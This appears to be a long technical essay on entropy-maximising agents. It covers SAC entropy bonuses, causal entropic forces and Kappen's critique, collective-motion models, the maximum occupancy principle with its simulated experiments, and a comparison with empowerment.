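In practice, SAC's target for the average entropy is usually negative. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) gives a default of −2 for its task. For the two-legged robot, Yu and colleagues set a target of −1.61 for each action dimension, which is the entropy of a uniform choice over a tenth of the range from −1 to 1.

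The bonus's effect on episode length can therefore reverse within a single training run. At first the policy is close to uniform over an interval of width 2, with an entropy of 0.69 per dimension, and the bonus favours longer episodes. Once the entropy falls below zero, the bonus penalises each further step. Yu and colleagues warn that an agent may then end an episode too early in tasks where it should stay alive. The temperature has usually fallen by then, which weakens this penalty.

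### Entropy only in the training loss

The stopping example also shows the effect of including entropy only in the policy's training loss, which Schulman and colleagues call "naive" entropy regularisation. They call the version with entropy in the returns "proper".

In the naive version, continuing is worth zero and stopping is worth r. If the policy adjusts fully to the critic, the agent stops with probability 1/(1 + exp(−r/α)), as it does under KL regularisation with a uniform default. At r = 0.1 this is 73 per cent. The agent sometimes continues, but only because its choice is noisy. The probability stays the same if the number of actions available after continuing rises from four to a million.

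### A checklist, and how strong the preference is

An entropy bonus gives an agent a reason to keep its options open if all of these conditions hold:

1. The entropy is part of the return, so that the value of a state includes the entropy of later choices.
2. The objective uses absolute entropy, or a KL penalty whose default policy still gives probability to the actions that the agent would lose.
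3. The agent can influence how much action entropy will be available later, either by moving between states that allow different amounts or by ending the episode.
4. The entropy per step is higher with the options than without them. If the alternative is an ending with no further bonus, the entropy must be above zero, which for continuous actions depends on the units.
5. The discount factor is high enough for the later choices to outweigh any immediate loss of entropy.

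Even then, the options may be duplicates. The agent will prefer having options that lead to different outcomes only if the list of actions doesn't contain many ways of doing the same thing.

The strength of the preference depends on whether the competing reward comes once or at every step. Let h be the extra entropy per step, in nats, that the agent gains by keeping its options open. From the next step onwards, this is worth

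γαh / (1 − γ)

in total. A single reward has to exceed this whole amount, which is why a small bonus of 0.139 a step can outweigh a reward of 13.

When the reward is steady, the horizon cancels out and the agent compares αh with the difference in reward per step. At α = 0.1, the agent would slightly favour the state with one action if its reward were 0.14 per step, over the state with four actions and no reward. If that reward were 1 per step, the agent would prefer the other state only if it had more than 22,000 equally good actions.

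## Do causal entropic forces produce intelligent behaviour?

An agent with an entropy bonus keeps its options open because it plans over its own later choices. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed that a physical force could have a similar effect on an object that has no reward or policy and cannot learn. In their simulations, discs under this force appeared to use tools and cooperate.

### A force towards more varied futures

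Physicists already explain some forces by entropy. A stretched polymer chain pulls its ends together because it can fold into many more shapes when it is slack than when it is taut. The force equals the temperature times the gradient of the entropy, which points in the direction where entropy rises fastest. Wissner-Gross and Freer apply the same formula to S_c, the causal path entropy of the system's present state X₀:

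F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

The "causal path temperature" T_c sets the strength of the force, and τ sets how far ahead the paths run. The force vanishes as τ goes to zero. It also vanishes if the system is deterministic or if its dynamics are the same everywhere, since no direction then leads to more varied paths.

The simulations therefore include both boundaries and noise. A heat bath at temperature T_r gives the forced parts of the system a random kick at short, regular intervals. For each forced coordinate, Wissner-Gross and Freer derive

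F = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

where f(0) is the first random kick on a path. The integral is an average of first kicks, in which a kick counts for more if the paths that follow it are more diverse. If kicks to the right open up more varied futures than kicks to the left, the force points right.

### The four simulations

In the first simulation, a particle moved in a two-dimensional box, with the force acting in both directions, and it went to the centre. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the centre is farthest from the walls and so gives random motion the most varied paths.

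In the second, a pole hung from a cart, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. An upright pole can reach any other angle with little extra energy. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but its direction of rotation would limit how it could move later.

Wissner-Gross and Freer based the other two simulations on tests of animal cognition. In the tool-use puzzle, a small disc lay inside a tube that was too narrow for a large disc to enter. The force acted on the large disc, which knocked a second small disc into the tube. This dislodged the first small disc, which the large disc could then push around.

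In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments could each push on a handle at one end of a string. The string ran around a bar that carried a third disc, out of reach of both. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling both ends at the same time worked much better than pulling one, and started the two discs at unequal positions so that they had to coordinate their timing. Each disc had its own causal entropic force. The discs lined up, pushed down together and brought the third disc within reach.

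These behaviours appeared only under two conditions. The energy scale of the force, k_B T_c, had to exceed that of the system's own dynamics, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. The horizon τ also had to be longer than the system's natural time scale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

Wissner-Gross and Freer believed this was the first time "only a simple physical process" had passed such tests. But calculating the force requires a model of the whole system and a survey of its possible futures. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) pointed out that nothing makes real particles obey the force, and that the researchers imposed it. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that natural selection might favour organisms that estimate the force by imagining many random futures.

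### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018) argues in *Comment* that the causal entropic force should be exactly zero under the stated assumptions. The four-step argument considers a system that moves in small discrete time steps.

1. In a Markov process, the path entropy is the sum of the entropies of the individual steps, each averaged over the states the system might have reached by then.
2. With Gaussian noise, the entropy of a step in one dimension is ½ ln(2πeν), where ν is the variance of the noise. Gravity and other internal forces move the centre of the distribution but do not change its width, so they have no effect on this entropy.
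3. If the noise is equally strong in every state, each step adds the same amount wherever the system is. The path entropy is therefore the same for every starting state.
4. The gradient of a constant is zero, so there is no force, whatever the values of T_c and τ.

The formula for the force gives the same answer. A path's −ln Pr is the sum of a term for the first kick and terms for the later steps. The first term is the same for equally strong kicks to the left and right, and the later terms have the same average after either kick, so the two kicks' contributions to the force cancel.

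A row of five squares shows why the intuition about the box can fail. Suppose a walker tosses a coin at each step to move left or right, and stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. Three tosses give eight equally likely paths from any square, so the path entropy is ln 8 = 2.08 nats both in the middle and beside a wall, even though paths near the wall cover less ground.

Kappen's premises match the original model. Wissner-Gross and Freer write the path probability as a first-order Markov chain, and the strength of the noise in their model depends on mass and temperature but not on position.

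### Can the force be rescued?

Absorbing walls would create a force. If the walker's path ends when it steps off the row, three tosses give an entropy of 2.08 nats from the middle square, 1.91 from the squares next to it and 1.39 from the end squares, so the gradient points to the centre. Wissner-Gross and Freer say that paths leaving the allowed region have zero probability, but that is also true of fully reflecting walls. According to Kappen, they specify elastic collisions in all four examples, and these collisions do not reduce the entropy.

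Wissner-Gross and Freer define paths by both position and momentum, and the claim about elastic collisions depends on including momentum. A particle that bounces off a wall can end up at the same position as one that never touched it, but the two are moving in opposite directions, so their paths remain distinct. If we recorded only the final position, the two would count as the same, and a diffusing particle that started at a flat wall would have 0.69 nats less entropy than one that started in open space.

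Hidden variables are another possible answer to Kappen's objection, because the visible part of a system need not be Markov even when the whole system is. Kappen allows that this might explain the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle in a box or the cart and pole. The explanation fits poorly with the original paper, which measures path diversity over all the system's degrees of freedom, including those on which the force does not act.

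Path entropy would also depend on the starting state if the noise varied from place to place, which it does not in the original model. Doubling the noise's standard deviation adds 0.69 nats per step in each dimension, so the force would push the system towards noisier regions, whether or not they offered more useful options.

Finally, the time steps could shrink to zero. Path entropy then has no finite limit, so Kappen considers the relative entropy between the system's paths and those of a reference system with the same noise but different internal forces. This relative entropy can depend on the starting state and might produce the reported force. But calculating it requires choosing a reference system, and Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one. They do not appear to have published a reply to Kappen.

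A later model suggests how a simulation could still produce a force. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, derive the same formula but have to estimate the path probabilities from a sample of random walks. They assign lower probabilities to walks that spread more widely around their average position. Walks that hit an obstacle tend to be more compact, so the estimated force points towards open space.

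In the simulation, this force increases the spatial spread of random walks, not their path entropy. In the row of squares, a cramped path and a spread-out path have the same probability, but this method would treat them differently. A similar estimate in the 2013 simulations could explain why the particle moved to the centre of its box.

### How the force differs from a planning agent

Even if path entropy varies between states, following its gradient is different from maximising it over a policy. The paths in the formula are those the system would take if random kicks continued and the causal entropic force never acted again. When the cart is balancing the pole, for example, the force depends on futures in which nothing balances the pole.

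Under the maximum occupancy principle (MOP), an agent instead values a state by what it will itself do later. Suppose the agent has ten button presses left in either of two rooms. Room A always has two buttons. Room B starts with four buttons. Three of them end the episode, and the fourth opens a hall with eight buttons for each of the nine remaining presses.

| How we value the room | Room A | Room B |
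|---|---|---|
| Entropy of random pressing | 6.93 nats | 6.07 nats |
| Highest entropy any policy can reach, without discounting | 6.93 nats | 18.71 nats |

Random pressing reaches the hall only a quarter of the time, so a force based on passive paths favours room A. A planning agent favours room B because it can almost always press the right button. Causal entropic forcing may therefore miss opportunities that take skill to reach, even when they would lead to far more varied futures.

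### The public criticism

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the theory in *The New Yorker* in 2013. *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013) reports their complaint that the physics is "made up", since real particles don't obviously behave this way. Ball replies that physicists often explore imaginary laws to learn what a system could do. Davis attributed part of the disagreement to differences between disciplines, because a physicist may admire a short equation whose results look roughly like intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and "care very little about parsimony".

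Ball became more sympathetic to the critics after watching a video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up. In the video, the company compared the discs to real cooperating animals and said its software could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so". Ball found the paper itself modest but saw little evidence for the claims in the video. Wissner-Gross also told Inside Science, "We basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence."

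A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* objected that the word "tool" was applied after the fact, since one can run a simulation, see where the discs end up, and then label them as a hand, a tool and a piece of food. The objection seems right for the tool-use puzzle. A chimpanzee pokes food out of a tube because it wants the food, while the force would release a pebble as readily as a peanut if both moved in the same way. The simulation shows that a general objective can lead to an indirect sequence of collisions, but not that the system pursues a particular goal. Other commenters thought "power" was a better word for what the force increases, or called the idea essentially identical to empowerment.

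Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, disputes the novelty of the theory of causal entropic forces and compares its main equations with similar ones from a model Canessa published in 2004. Both define a force as temperature times an entropy gradient, but Canessa's equations use the probabilities of a system's states, while those for causal entropic forces use paths up to a future horizon.

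### Crowds that choose the same door

Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, apply the idea to groups of animals and people, but without assuming a force. They assume that an observer knows as little as possible about which future each individual will take, so every available path is equally likely. This is close to Ziebart's use of entropy as a measure of the researcher's uncertainty. They see no clear reason for an animal or person to want more entropy.

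In their example, eight individuals choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, and each door is equally likely to be the one with four. Each individual chooses the door with four options with probability 4/5, so all eight choose the same door 17 per cent of the time. If each tossed a coin, they would do so 0.8 per cent of the time.

Nobody in the example can see behind the doors, so the calculation does not explain how the group comes to agree. Mann and Garnett suggest that animals have evolved social rules with this effect. In a more general version, each door leads to a randomly branching tree of futures. If neither tree can die out, and a people have already chosen door A and b have chosen door B, the next person chooses A with probability

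(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

With three people at A and one at B, this is 67 per cent. The rule is a form of Weber's law, under which people and animals respond to proportional differences, and studies of insects, fish and humans support it. Other studies find that individuals follow a majority more strongly than the rule predicts. Mann and Garnett suggest that many small Weber-type responses could add up to this stronger effect.

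The evidence for Weber's law only weakly supports the entropy principle, because the formula is the same as Laplace's rule of succession, a standard result for someone who initially believes every proportion is equally likely. Someone who started with that belief and learned about the doors from other people's choices could arrive at the same rule without any interest in entropy.

The model also predicts that groups avoid danger better than individuals. If one member sees a threat and turns away, the others tend to follow, especially when some choices are likely to lead to a dead end. Mann and Garnett acknowledge that the model does not cover groups whose members have conflicting preferences.

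### Flocks and chains

Hornischer and colleagues simulated 800 discs, each following its estimated entropic force. The pattern depended on how far the imagined random walks reached. The discs were scattered at random at 0.8 disc diameters, and formed short chains at 3.2, a labyrinth at 5.6 and a honeycomb of cells at about 10. Forming a chain gives each disc more open space on either side, so a preference for space can make the discs line up.

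In other models, agents choose moves instead of following a force. *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Turner, 2023) simulates animals that can each continue straight ahead at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees to either side. Each animal examines every sequence of moves up to a horizon, typically six steps, and predicts what it would see along the way, assuming that its neighbours continue in a straight line. It then makes the move that leads to the most varied set of views.

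This objective avoids Kappen's problem. Each of the five moves leads to the same number of later move sequences, so path entropy alone would not favour any of them. But different sequences can lead to the same view, and an animal that drifts away from the group would see little change whatever it did.

With fast movement and moderate turning, the animals formed a tight flock flying in almost the same direction. Other settings produced disordered or rotating groups. The flock became slightly more orderly when Turner added random noise to each animal's predictions of its neighbours, and was most orderly at about 5 to 7 degrees of noise per step. Turner argues that this amount matched the neighbours' real variation and made the predictions more accurate. About 45 degrees of noise in the predictions destroyed the common direction, but only about 12 degrees was needed when the noise affected the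 animals' actual movements.

Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, obtained lifelike group movement from agents that maximise the number of different future states they can reach. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) reports that this objective makes a group align and stay together, whereas agents that each maximise their own empowerment form bands moving in opposite directions.

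Complex patterns can form without foresight. In *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025), the agents do not maximise anything. They wander at random on a grid and stop when they touch at least two others. They gather into long chains, and a connected cluster spans the grid once they fill about 46 per cent of it, compared with 59.3 per cent for agents that are placed at random and never move.

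Andrecut attributes the clustering to an attractive entropic force, because the entropy of the surroundings of empty squares peaks at the same 46 per cent. A simpler explanation is that agents wander until they meet a cluster, where the stopping rule keeps them.

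## How does an agent behave when entropy is its only goal?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give a planning agent entropy as its only goal. Under their maximum occupancy principle (MOP), food and safety matter only because they let the agent keep behaving unpredictably.

### One return, two weights

A MOP agent collects the following return along a path:

R = −Σₜ γᵗ ( α ln π(aₜ|sₜ) + β ln p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) )

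Here p is the probability of the next state, α is positive and β is zero or more. The reward is largest when an unlikely action is followed by an unlikely outcome. The average return over paths is the discounted, weighted sum of action and transition entropies.

The optimal policy is again a softmax, with the transition entropy added to the value of what follows:

π(a|s) ∝ exp( ( β H(S′|s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] ) / α )

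Without a reward to set the scale, only the ratio β/α affects behaviour. Suppose one action has two equally likely outcomes, another has a single certain outcome, and the future looks the same after all three outcomes. At α = β = 1, the agent chooses the first action twice as often as the second, and at β = 0 it chooses them equally often.

Most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, so the agent values only the unpredictability of its own actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that this case is the standard entropy-regularised objective with every reward set to zero.

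### Is entropy the only measure of occupancy?

The argument for entropy starts from the idea that an agent gains "occupancy" each time it makes a transition, meaning an action together with its outcome. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues impose four conditions on this gain:

1. It depends only on the transition's probability, p.
2. It is larger for less probable transitions.
3. It changes smoothly with p.
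4. The expected occupancy of a two-step path is the expected occupancy of the first step plus that of the second.

They prove that only C(p) = −k ln p, with k positive, meets all four conditions, and the average of this gain is Shannon entropy. The fourth condition requires the gain of a path to equal the sum of the gains of its steps. For example, a transition of probability ½ followed by one of probability ¼ makes a path of probability ⅛, and ln 8 = ln 2 + ln 4. The simpler gain 1 − p meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because it gives the path 0.875 and the two steps a total of 1.25. The fourth condition therefore rules out Tsallis entropy, which is proportional to the average of 1 − p.

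Under the first condition, the gain depends only on p, so it is the same whether a place is new to the agent or familiar. An agent that moves unpredictably around a single room therefore keeps accumulating occupancy indefinitely, even though "occupying space" suggests covering new ground.

The theorem also treats an action and its outcome as one event, which supports weighting the two entropies equally. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues add separate weights afterwards as a generalisation, so the theorem gives no particular reason to set β = 0. The value of β makes no difference in a deterministic environment, but it can matter in one of their β = 0 experiments, which includes a cat that moves at random.

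### Avoiding death without a penalty for dying

Death is an absorbing state with a value of zero. If the set of actions is finite, no state can have a lower value, so the agent avoids death even though nothing penalises dying.

How strongly it does so depends on how close death is. Suppose an agent has nine possible moves at every step. One move is eating, which restores its energy to 5, and each of the other eight uses up one unit. At zero energy it dies. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, solving the soft Bellman equation gives these probabilities:

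| Energy left | Probability of eating |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.9999999 |

With a full reserve, the agent picks among the nine moves almost at random. Purely random choice would make it eat 11 per cent of the time. With one unit left, any move except eating is fatal and loses about 18 nats of future entropy, so the agent fails to eat only about once in 7 million times. An agent that always picked at random would starve after about seven steps on average.

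This caution depends on the horizon. With γ = 0.5, the same agent eats only 52 per cent of the time when it has one unit left, because it gives little weight to the future it would lose.

### Four rooms with food

The main experiments compare MOP agents with agents that receive a reward of 1 for every step they stay alive. The rewarded agents would normally behave almost deterministically, so Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made them take a random action with a fixed probability ε. They usually chose ε so that both kinds of agent survived equally long on average.

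In the first experiment, the agent moved through four connected rooms. Each room was five by five squares, with food in one corner. The agent could step in eight directions or stay still, except where walls blocked a move. Each step used one unit of energy, a visit to food restored ten, and the agent could store at most 100. The reward agent also received a tiny bonus for food to break ties, and its ε was 0.45.

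Over episodes of 50,000 steps, the MOP agent moved through all four rooms. It visited every square of the arena except when each meal provided little energy. The reward agent spent most of its time near one food source, and a random walker died before it had seen much of the arena. When the MOP agent was near food and its energy had fallen to 5, it went to the food with little or no variation.

The reward agent behaves cautiously partly because of how it randomises. At ε = 0.45 it picks a move at random almost half the time, even when it is about to starve, so it has to stay near food to live as long as the MOP agent, which randomises when it is safer to do so.

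### A mouse that uses both routes

In the second experiment, the agent was a mouse in an arena with an obstacle in the middle. A cat tended to chase the mouse, the only food was in a far corner, and the mouse had a small home that the cat couldn't enter. The mouse often approached the cat and then circled the obstacle, which drew the cat away from the food.

Over 70 episodes of 500 steps for each size of energy reserve, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that the MOP mouse circled clockwise about half the time. The reward-seeking mouse, with ε = 0.06, strongly preferred clockwise, using it for up to 90 per cent of its circuits. A reward maximiser has no reason to use the slightly worse direction, whereas an entropy maximiser gains from using both as long as they are almost equally safe. The MOP mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy but risked being caught when it was close to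 starving.

### The dancing pole

A cart on a short track carried a hinged pole. It could push itself left or right with a large or small force, or do nothing. The episode ended if the cart reached either end of the track or the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. The MOP agent swung the pole from side to side across much of this range, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. The reward agent kept the pole nearly upright.

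The main comparison used a reward agent with ε = 0, so part of the contrast was between a random policy and a deterministic one. In a second comparison, with ε set so that the two agents' lifetimes matched, the reward agent still varied its position and angle much less than the MOP agent.

### A robot trained on zero reward

In the largest test, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic (SAC) and a reward of zero at every step. An episode ended if the robot's torso dropped too low or rose too high. The robot learned to stay on its feet and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. It travelled much farther from its starting point than a reward-maximising agent with the same average survival time, which spent long periods hardly moving.

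They then gave the robot an energy reserve of 200 steps and placed food some distance away. The MOP robot walked straight to the food, then made random excursions from it. It reached the food sooner than the reward robot and by more varied routes. The analysis left out one of the five reward agents, which often failed to find the food.

A later paper, *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, reports that MOP agents are also drawn to objects they can play with or use as tools to reach larger areas.

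### When the agent cannot see whether there is food

In all these experiments, the agent knew its complete situation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) tested a MOP agent that had to estimate part of its situation. Two food sources stood in opposite corners of a five-by-five grid. At each step, each source had a 20 per cent chance of switching between full and empty. The agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it.

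The agent could store 30 units of energy, and each meal provided 15. Above about 15 units it moved quite randomly over the grid, and at 15 or below it focused on reaching food. It travelled between the two food sources about once every 75 steps, although the trip took at least eight steps and the food might be gone when it arrived.

### Attraction to noise

A positive β rewards the agent for going where it cannot predict what will happen. Researchers who study curiosity call a related difficulty the "noisy TV problem", because an agent that seeks unpredictable observations may stay in front of a television showing static.

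Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy. Whatever the agent did there, it moved at random to a neighbouring square or stayed where it was. Agents with a larger β spent more time in that room, and agents with a higher discount factor spent less.

A rough calculation shows that an agent with a longer horizon should tolerate less risk of starving. In the middle of the noisy room, each step has nine equally likely outcomes, which at β = 0.3 earns the agent an extra 0.3 × ln 9 = 0.66 nats. But the agent can't reliably reach food from there, and if it starves it loses a future worth up to ln 9/(1 − γ), which is 22 nats at γ = 0.9 and 220 at γ = 0.99. The bonus is therefore cancelled by a risk of death of about 3 per cent per step at γ = 0.9, but only 0.3 per cent at γ = 0.99.

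The four-legged robot had a similar choice in an arena where noise disturbed its movements in one half. The transition entropy was the same for any amount of noise above zero, so this term rewarded a harmless wobble as much as one that could knock the robot over. With slight noise, robots with a positive β preferred the noisy half. With stronger noise, robots with a zero or small β avoided it, though raising β still made it more attractive.

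In the cart and pole task, pushes sometimes failed on the noisy half of the track. At β = 1, the cart spent the most time there when the failure rate was intermediate. This fits the formula, since uncertainty about whether a push will work is greatest when pushes fail half the time, and higher failure rates make the pole harder to control.

### Is the agent being kind to its pet?

In one experiment, β affected how an agent treated a pet that moved at random. The two shared a five-by-five arena with a fence down the middle. When closed, the fence confined the pet to one side but didn't block the agent, which could open or close the fence with a lever in one corner. The experiment didn't model energy or death.

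At β = 0 the fence was open about half the time, since the agent treated using the lever like any other action. At β = 1 the agent left it open almost all the time. A confined pet has at most six possible next positions, compared with nine for a free one, so opening the fence raises the maximum transition entropy from 1.79 to 2.20 nats. To keep the fence open, the agent has to avoid using the lever, which makes its own actions less varied.

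The agent lets the pet out because it gains from the pet's unpredictability, not from the pet's welfare, though Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. The agent would have no such reason to free a pet that always walked the same route once out. It would also open the fence just as readily for a ball that rolled about at random.

### Is it really free of reward?

MOP has no reward function that includes food, cats or walking, but the designer still has to specify what counts as an action, how energy works and when the agent is dead.

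The number of available actions can act as a reward. Action entropy equals the logarithm of that number, ln|A(s)|, minus the policy's KL divergence from a uniform default policy. In the example with nine moves, the agent's objective is therefore equivalent to a reward of ln 9 = 2.20 for every step alive, minus a penalty for departing from random behaviour. In the four rooms, the reward is 2.20 on open floor, typically 1.79 beside a wall, 1.39 in a corner and zero when the agent is dead.

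Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define an extrinsic reward as any function of state and action that does not depend on the policy or the transition probabilities. The term ln|A(s)| fits this definition, so MOP with β = 0 can be read as a survival reward combined with KL regularisation, although nobody has to specify the reward explicitly.

The MOP agent's richer behaviour in the experiments is evidence for adaptive randomness rather than for removing reward. Both the MOP agent and the survival-rewarded agent had an incentive to survive, but the MOP agent adapted its randomness to the danger, while the survival-rewarded agent randomised at a fixed rate. With the right KL penalty, a survival-rewarded agent would have behaved exactly like the MOP agent.

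Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that treating MOP as a special case with zero reward obscures its main achievement, which is goal-directed behaviour that no one specified. In the four-room environment, they made one agent eat more by rewarding it for eating and lowering the temperature. They made a MOP agent eat more by shrinking its energy reserve, so that it had to eat more often to stay alive. The eating rate changed similarly in both cases, which suggests that a small reserve can affect eating much as a reward for food does.

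### Kiefer's hidden constraint

Kiefer's deeper objection is that the survival instinct depends on treating death as a low-entropy state. Physically, a dying organism loses the boundary between itself and its surroundings, and its matter disperses. This raises total entropy, even though the organism no longer causes any of the increase. Other things being equal, death "ought to be attractive" to a MOP agent unless its model already separates the agent from its environment.

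Whether an entropy-maximising agent avoids death depends on β and on how death is modelled. Suppose a living agent has nine actions with deterministic results, and after it dies a current carries its body to one of ten equally likely places at every step. At α = β = 1, living yields at most 2.20 nats a step and being dead yields ln 10 = 2.30, so the agent does better by dying. Treating death as a single unchanging state removes this incentive. At β = 0, the body's drifting adds nothing to the objective, and the agent still avoids death because a dead agent has no choice of action. But the model then assumes from the start an agent whose choices are what matters. Kiefer regards this division into actions and states as an implicit constraint that the agent must go on existing.

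Kiefer also wondered whether pure MOP agents would do as well in less predictable environments. The experiment with hidden food partly answers this, since the agent coped with uncertainty about its next meal. It doesn't address the main objection, because Mylonas and Moreno-Bote again set the value of every zero-energy state to zero. They accept that the survival mechanism is implicit in the treatment of terminal states, but argue that the agent still needs no engineered reward or strong prior preferences.

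*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) arranges behaviour in a hierarchy, with a single intrinsic objective at the top and drives, goals and extrinsic rewards below it. Sugar and protein, for example, are only means to that objective. Having one final objective avoids an infinite regress in which every goal needs a further goal to explain it. The body and cognitive limits supply the constraints and boundary conditions under which the agent pursues the objective.

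This is a reasonable answer for animals. Any theory of mouse behaviour has to include the facts that mice need food and can't act when dead. But simulations can't settle whether mice or people actually maximise entropy. Moreno-Bote and colleagues point to newborns' spontaneous movements and children's curiosity as behaviour that reward explains poorly, but other theories of intrinsic motivation address the same behaviour.

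The answer is weaker for robots, because the designer chooses the boundary conditions. A real robot that falls over isn't dead, and the simulated one "died" only because the program ended the episode. Even the units of the actions affect the result, as they do for any entropy bonus on continuous actions. If the program expressed the robot's motor settings on a scale from −0.1 to 0.1 instead of −1 to 1, the action entropy would always be negative. With death still worth zero, the robot's best policy would then be to fall over as soon as it could.

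## Is seeking entropy the same as seeking empowerment?

Empowerment is an older proposal for agents with no external reward. Like MOP, it favours states with many possible futures, but it counts only futures the agent can select through its actions.

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) suggested empowerment as a goal that might suit any organism. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Good players of the board game Othello also try to keep many moves available. But Klyubin and colleagues argue that counting actions is not enough, because several actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results.

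### Actions as messages to one's own sensors

Suppose an agent chooses a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, in advance, carries it out, and then reads its sensors, Sₜ₊ₙ. Its n-step empowerment is

Eₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where I is mutual information and the maximum runs over all probability distributions for the action sequence. Shannon called this maximum the capacity of a communication channel. Here the actions are the message, the world is the channel and the agent's later sensor reading is what arrives.

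Empowerment covers only effects the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result.

In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to a count. Mutual information equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), and the second term is zero because each action has a certain result. The first term is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. As *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) derives, empowerment is then

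E = ln(number of distinct reachable outcomes)

For example, suppose three of four buttons open door 1 and the fourth opens door 2. The agent can reach two outcomes, so its empowerment is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Pressing every button equally often would convey only 0.56 nats, because door 1 would open three quarters of the time.

The usual way to find the best distribution is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between calculating how likely each action is to have caused each outcome and shifting probability towards actions that are easier to identify from their outcomes. In the example, when door 1 opens, each of the first three buttons has a ⅓ chance of being the cause, while door 2 opens only for the fourth. This gives the buttons weights of ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 1, which scale to probabilities of ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ and ½, so each door now opens half the time. Larger problems usually need many rounds.

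Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose each of two buttons opens its intended door 90 per cent of the time and the other door otherwise. Empowerment is then 0.37 nats, down from 0.69 without noise, and it falls to zero when the buttons work only 50 per cent of the time. As reliability drops from 100 to 50 per cent, the entropy of the transition rises from 0 to 0.69 nats, so a MOP agent with a positive β would value the noise that reduces its control.

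### Three states, three rankings

Consider a single action in each of three states, with all quantities in nats.

| State | Action entropy | Empowerment | Transition entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions, one outcome | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Two actions, two outcomes | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One action, four random outcomes | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

A different state ranks first on each measure. With α = β = 1, MOP adds action and transition entropy with equal weights. On this sum, the state where the agent has real control comes last, at 0.69 against 1.39 for each of the other two.

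The measures can also disagree in an ordinary room. Suppose an agent on a large square grid can move in four directions or stay still, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. We can count its possible futures over five steps in three ways.

| What we count | From the middle | From a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Action sequences | 3,125 | 3,125 |
| Distinct routes | 3,125 | 751 |
| Squares where the agent can end up | 61 | 21 |

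Under the path-count formula, the preferences of an agent that maximises undiscounted action entropy depend only on the first row, so it is indifferent between the middle and the corner. Empowerment is the logarithm of the last row, 4.11 nats in the middle and 3.04 in the corner, so an empowerment-seeking agent moves away from the walls. MOP agents had a similar incentive in the four-room experiment only because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues removed blocked moves from the available actions.

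Seeking entropy and seeking empowerment lead to the same states in some environments. *C-STEP* (2026) considers an agent with continuous actions and deterministic results, and adds a little normally distributed noise to keep its empowerment finite. Because the noise subtracts the same constant in every state, the most empowered states are those where the agent can make the entropy of its next state largest. This is the entropy of the outcome, which may differ from the entropy of the action.

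If every action sequence leads to a different state, empowerment equals the highest possible action entropy. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) notes that empowerment then takes its maximum value everywhere, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one state over another.

### When empowerment misjudges control

Standard empowerment depends only on where the agent is after n steps. Suppose one traveller must choose between two package tours, a museum followed by a beach or a park followed by some hills. A second traveller can choose the museum or the park, and then either the beach or the hills. Each traveller has two possible locations at each stop, so both have an empowerment of 0.69 nats at both horizons, although the second has four possible itineraries and the first has only two.

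Path entropy is a better measure here, at most 0.69 nats for the first traveller and 1.39 for the second. POWER, the average reward an agent could obtain across many possible goals, is also higher for the second. Empowerment can distinguish them too if we treat the whole sequence of sensor readings as the message received, a variant that Klyubin and colleagues allow.

The choice of horizon can also be arbitrary. A commuter who can visit either of two offices at every odd-numbered step, but must be at home at every even-numbered one, has an empowerment of 0.69 nats at odd horizons and zero at even ones. This alternation continues however far ahead the horizon is set, so a longer horizon doesn't resolve which value to use.

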